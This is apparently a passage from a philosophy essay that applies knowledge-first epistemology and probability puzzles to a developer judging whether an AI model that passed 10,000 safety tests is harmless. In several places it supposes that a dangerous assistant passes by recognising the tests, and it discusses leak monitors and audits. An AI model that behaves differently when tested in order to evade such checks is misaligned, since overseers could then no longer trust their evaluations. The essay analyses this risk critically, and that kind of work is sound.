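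Suppose that a monitoring program reports a leak, as it does for half of dangerous assistants and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the absence claim stays in the developer's evidence, she must conclude that the alarm is false. This is a version of a puzzle that philosophers credit to Saul Kripke, about whether someone who knows a thing may ignore all evidence against it. The usual answer is that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and Williamson agrees that people can lose evidence. The alarm may therefore take away the developer's knowledge even if the assistant is harmless. If *q* was one half, her probability that the assistant is dangerous returns to 5.3 per cent, and the alarm raises it to 74 per cent. So E=K lets her respond sensibly to an alarm, but her earlier calculation gave her no reason to install one.

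Williamson also thinks we should judge people by their habits of gathering evidence, as well as by how well their evidence supports their beliefs. In his example, a man choosing between job applicants reads the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender much more carefully than the rest. Everything he believes about the candidates might be knowledge, and his evidence might favour the person he votes for, but he has still been negligent. A developer who stops testing once she is satisfied may be negligent in the same way. Williamson adds that how much evidence one should gather depends partly on the importance of the decision. But to judge that importance, the developer has to take the possible catastrophe seriously, which she can't do if she gives it a probability of zero.

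### Inferring a claim and then using it as evidence

Jeffrey Dunn has objected that E=K can't consistently allow people to gain evidence by inference from other evidence. In the developer's case, if *q* is one half, passing the tests raises the probability of the absence claim from 90 per cent to 94.7 per cent. If she then comes to know the claim by inferring it from the passes, E=K raises its probability to 100 per cent. But there have been no new tests, so it is hard to see what accounts for the last 5.3 points.

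Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, answers by separating three times:

1. Before the tests, she knows neither the results nor the absence claim.
2. When she learns the results, the probability of the absence claim rises to 94.7 per cent.
3. When she accepts the claim outright, she comes to know it if circumstances are favourable, and her evidence grows.

He gives the example of white smoke from the Sistine Chapel, the signal that the cardinals have elected a pope. A disaffected guard could have lit the fire, so the smoke doesn't make an election certain. If the signal is genuine, an onlooker who accepts it still learns that there is a new pope. In another example, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and eventually learns that all the balls are red. Her circumstances are favourable partly because she wasn't drawing the same ball each time.

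This shows that E=K is consistent, which is what Dunn denied. It gives less support to the developer's jump from 94.7 to 100 per cent, because the missing 5.3 per cent is the probability that circumstances were unfavourable and the assistant passed by recognising the tests. A guard lighting a false signal is a remote possibility, but models often recognise tests, so her inference is more like trusting the smoke in a city where guards have often lit false fires.

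There is still a good argument for letting some inferred claims into the evidence. Bird (2018), in *Evidence and Inference*, characterises evidence as whatever allows us to make inferences that extend our knowledge, and argues that E=K follows. The test record also depends on inference. Nobody watched the assistant complete 10,000 tasks, and the developer inferred that it had passed from a scoring program's summary. Excluding all inferred claims from the evidence would therefore exclude the passes too.

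The developer can usually check the scoring program separately, for instance by giving it leaks she has planted, but she has no separate check on the claim that the assistant is harmless if her only ground for it is the 10,000 passes. Listing both "the assistant passed 10,000 tests" and "the assistant is harmless" would suggest to a regulator that she has two grounds for confidence when she has one.

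### A thousand coins on different planets

In *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, Bacon found that E=K has strange consequences even for fair coins. Suppose people on many different planets will flip a total of 1,000 fair coins tomorrow, and no flip can affect another. Bacon assumes you know the coins won't all land heads. If the flips were independent given what you know, the probability of 1,000 heads would be the product of the 1,000 separate probabilities of heads. Since you know this outcome won't occur, the product must be zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so you would already know that some particular coin will land tails, which is absurd. The flips are therefore not independent given what you know.

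The effect is easy to see with three coins, though nobody would really know that so few won't all land heads. If you did know this, seven equally likely sequences would remain. The first coin lands heads in three of them, so its probability of landing heads would be 3/7. If you then learned that the other two had landed heads, the probability would fall to zero. The other coins would therefore be evidence about the first, even if they were on Earth and it was near Alpha Centauri.

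Bacon goes further with three assumptions about learning. When you see how one coin lands, you learn that outcome and lose no other knowledge. You still can't rule out any combination of results for the other coins that you couldn't rule out before. No coin is more informative than another. He derives from these assumptions that the sequences you can't rule out are those that differ from the actual one in at most a fixed number of places. If that number is ten and a coin will in fact land tails, the evidential probability that it lands tails is about 99 per cent, because nearly all the remaining sequences agree with the actual one about that coin. If the number is 60, the probability is 94 per cent.

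This is uncomfortable for Williamson because he wants evidential probabilities to measure how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim. Nobody should bet at 99 to 1 on a fair coin, and nobody has better reason to expect tails just because the coin will land tails. You also couldn't use the figure, because you can't tell whether the probability of tails for a particular coin is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Calculating the probability of a clean test record by multiplying the chances of separate passes raises a related problem. If the developer knows anything about how a long series of tests will turn out as a whole, the tests may not be independent given what she knows, even if nothing connects them.

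Schulz (2021), in *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge, Probability and Conditionals*, notes that many philosophers would deny that you know the coins won't all land heads, just as they deny that anyone can know from the odds alone that a ticket lost. Bacon answers that this denial leads to widespread scepticism, and that rejecting closure doesn't help. Whatever a person's evidence entails has an evidential probability of 1, whether or not she knows it. If Anna knows that she won't be able to afford a safari, her evidence entails that ticket 54 will lose. The ticket's evidential probability of winning is then zero even if she doesn't know that it will lose, and by that calculation she should sell it for a penny.

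Keeping the absence claim out of the evidence is therefore not enough to keep the risk above zero. Suppose the laboratory's manager knows that it will hold an open day in June, which it couldn't do after a catastrophe. Under E=K, his evidence includes the open day, so the probability of a catastrophe before then is zero, though he may never have thought about the assistant. Either he doesn't know that the open day will happen, or he needs some other probability to decide about risks.

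### Smaller evidence bases

Bacon himself proposes counting as evidence only what a person has seen, heard, felt, remembered or learned in some similarly direct way. He also suggests that nothing can be evidence until its objective chance is 1. The chance requirement excludes the deployment claim, because the period of use is still to come. It doesn't exclude a true absence claim, because training has already settled whether the assistant has the tendency. But nobody has learned directly that the assistant lacks it, so the absence claim isn't evidence either. The figure of 5.3 per cent or 5 in a million therefore stays the same whether or not the developer knows the claim.

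This narrower view gives a higher probability of danger, because the developer has seen only the scoring program's report. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the program misses every leak, and *q* is 0.000045, the probability that the assistant is dangerous rises from 5 in a million to about 0.2 per cent, more than 400 times as high. Under E=K, she avoids this increase if she knows that the passes were genuine. The narrower view requires the developer to estimate how often her instruments fail, which seems a good habit when the harm could be severe.

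Goodman and Salow treat evidence as only part of what a person knows. On their view, she can also have inductive knowledge, which goes beyond the evidence and can have a probability below 1. When *q* is 0.000045, the absence claim has a probability of about 99.9995 per cent, so the developer may know it on their theory if the threshold is 99 per cent. Even if she does, the probability of danger is still 5 in a million and the audit is still worth $300. When *q* is one half, the claim falls short of the threshold and she doesn't know it.

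Goodman and Salow support the distinction with an example. Somebody repeatedly flips 100 fair coins at once and stops when they all land heads. You know that this won't happen on the first round. You also know that it will happen by some extremely distant round *N*. You then watch the first round, and the coins don't all land heads. You have seen only what you already knew, yet the reasoning that gave you *N* now gives you *N* + 1, and you no longer know that the flipping will stop by round *N*. If everything you knew were already evidence, watching the first round should have made no difference.

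The distinction also stops the developer from improving her results without running more tests. On their theory, with an even prior, 10,000 passes let her know that the failure rate is below 4.6 in 10,000. If she added this to her evidence and applied the same 99 per cent rule again, the bound would fall to 3.9 in 10,000, then to 3.5, and after ten additions to about 2.3. Williamson can avoid this too, because he doesn't hold that a probability of 99 per cent is enough for knowledge. The problem arises from combining his rule about evidence with their rule about knowledge, so nobody should accept both.

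On interest-relative views, E=K implies that the evidence base shrinks as the stakes rise. Suppose that *q* is one half and a dangerous assistant leaks one time in ten. At the furniture company, where the assistant saves $100 and a leak costs $5,000, the expected loss is about $26. The company should use the assistant whether or not it takes the absence claim for granted, so on Weatherson's version the developer may know the claim, in which case her probability of danger is zero. At the biological laboratory, where a leak costs $10 million, the expected loss is about $53,000. Taking the claim for granted would change the decision, so she doesn't know it there, and her probability of danger is 5.3 per cent again.

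On this version, a probability of zero enters the calculation only where it makes no difference to the choice. Suppose somebody offers the furniture company the same kind of audit for $10. The audit would save about $13 on average, so it is worth buying, but it would be worth nothing if the company took the absence claim for granted. The company therefore no longer knows the claim once it has to decide about the audit. Using a probability of zero does much less harm on this view than if knowledge has a fixed standard, provided that somebody raises the question of further testing.

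The developer still has to decide what to put in her report, and her readers will have different amounts at stake. Hill and Schechter point out that Hawthorne himself thinks someone can know a claim in one practical setting without being able to rely on it in every other. A developer who holds such a view should give the laboratory her test record and her estimate of *q* so that it can work out the risk itself, even if she knows the absence claim when she deals with the furniture company.
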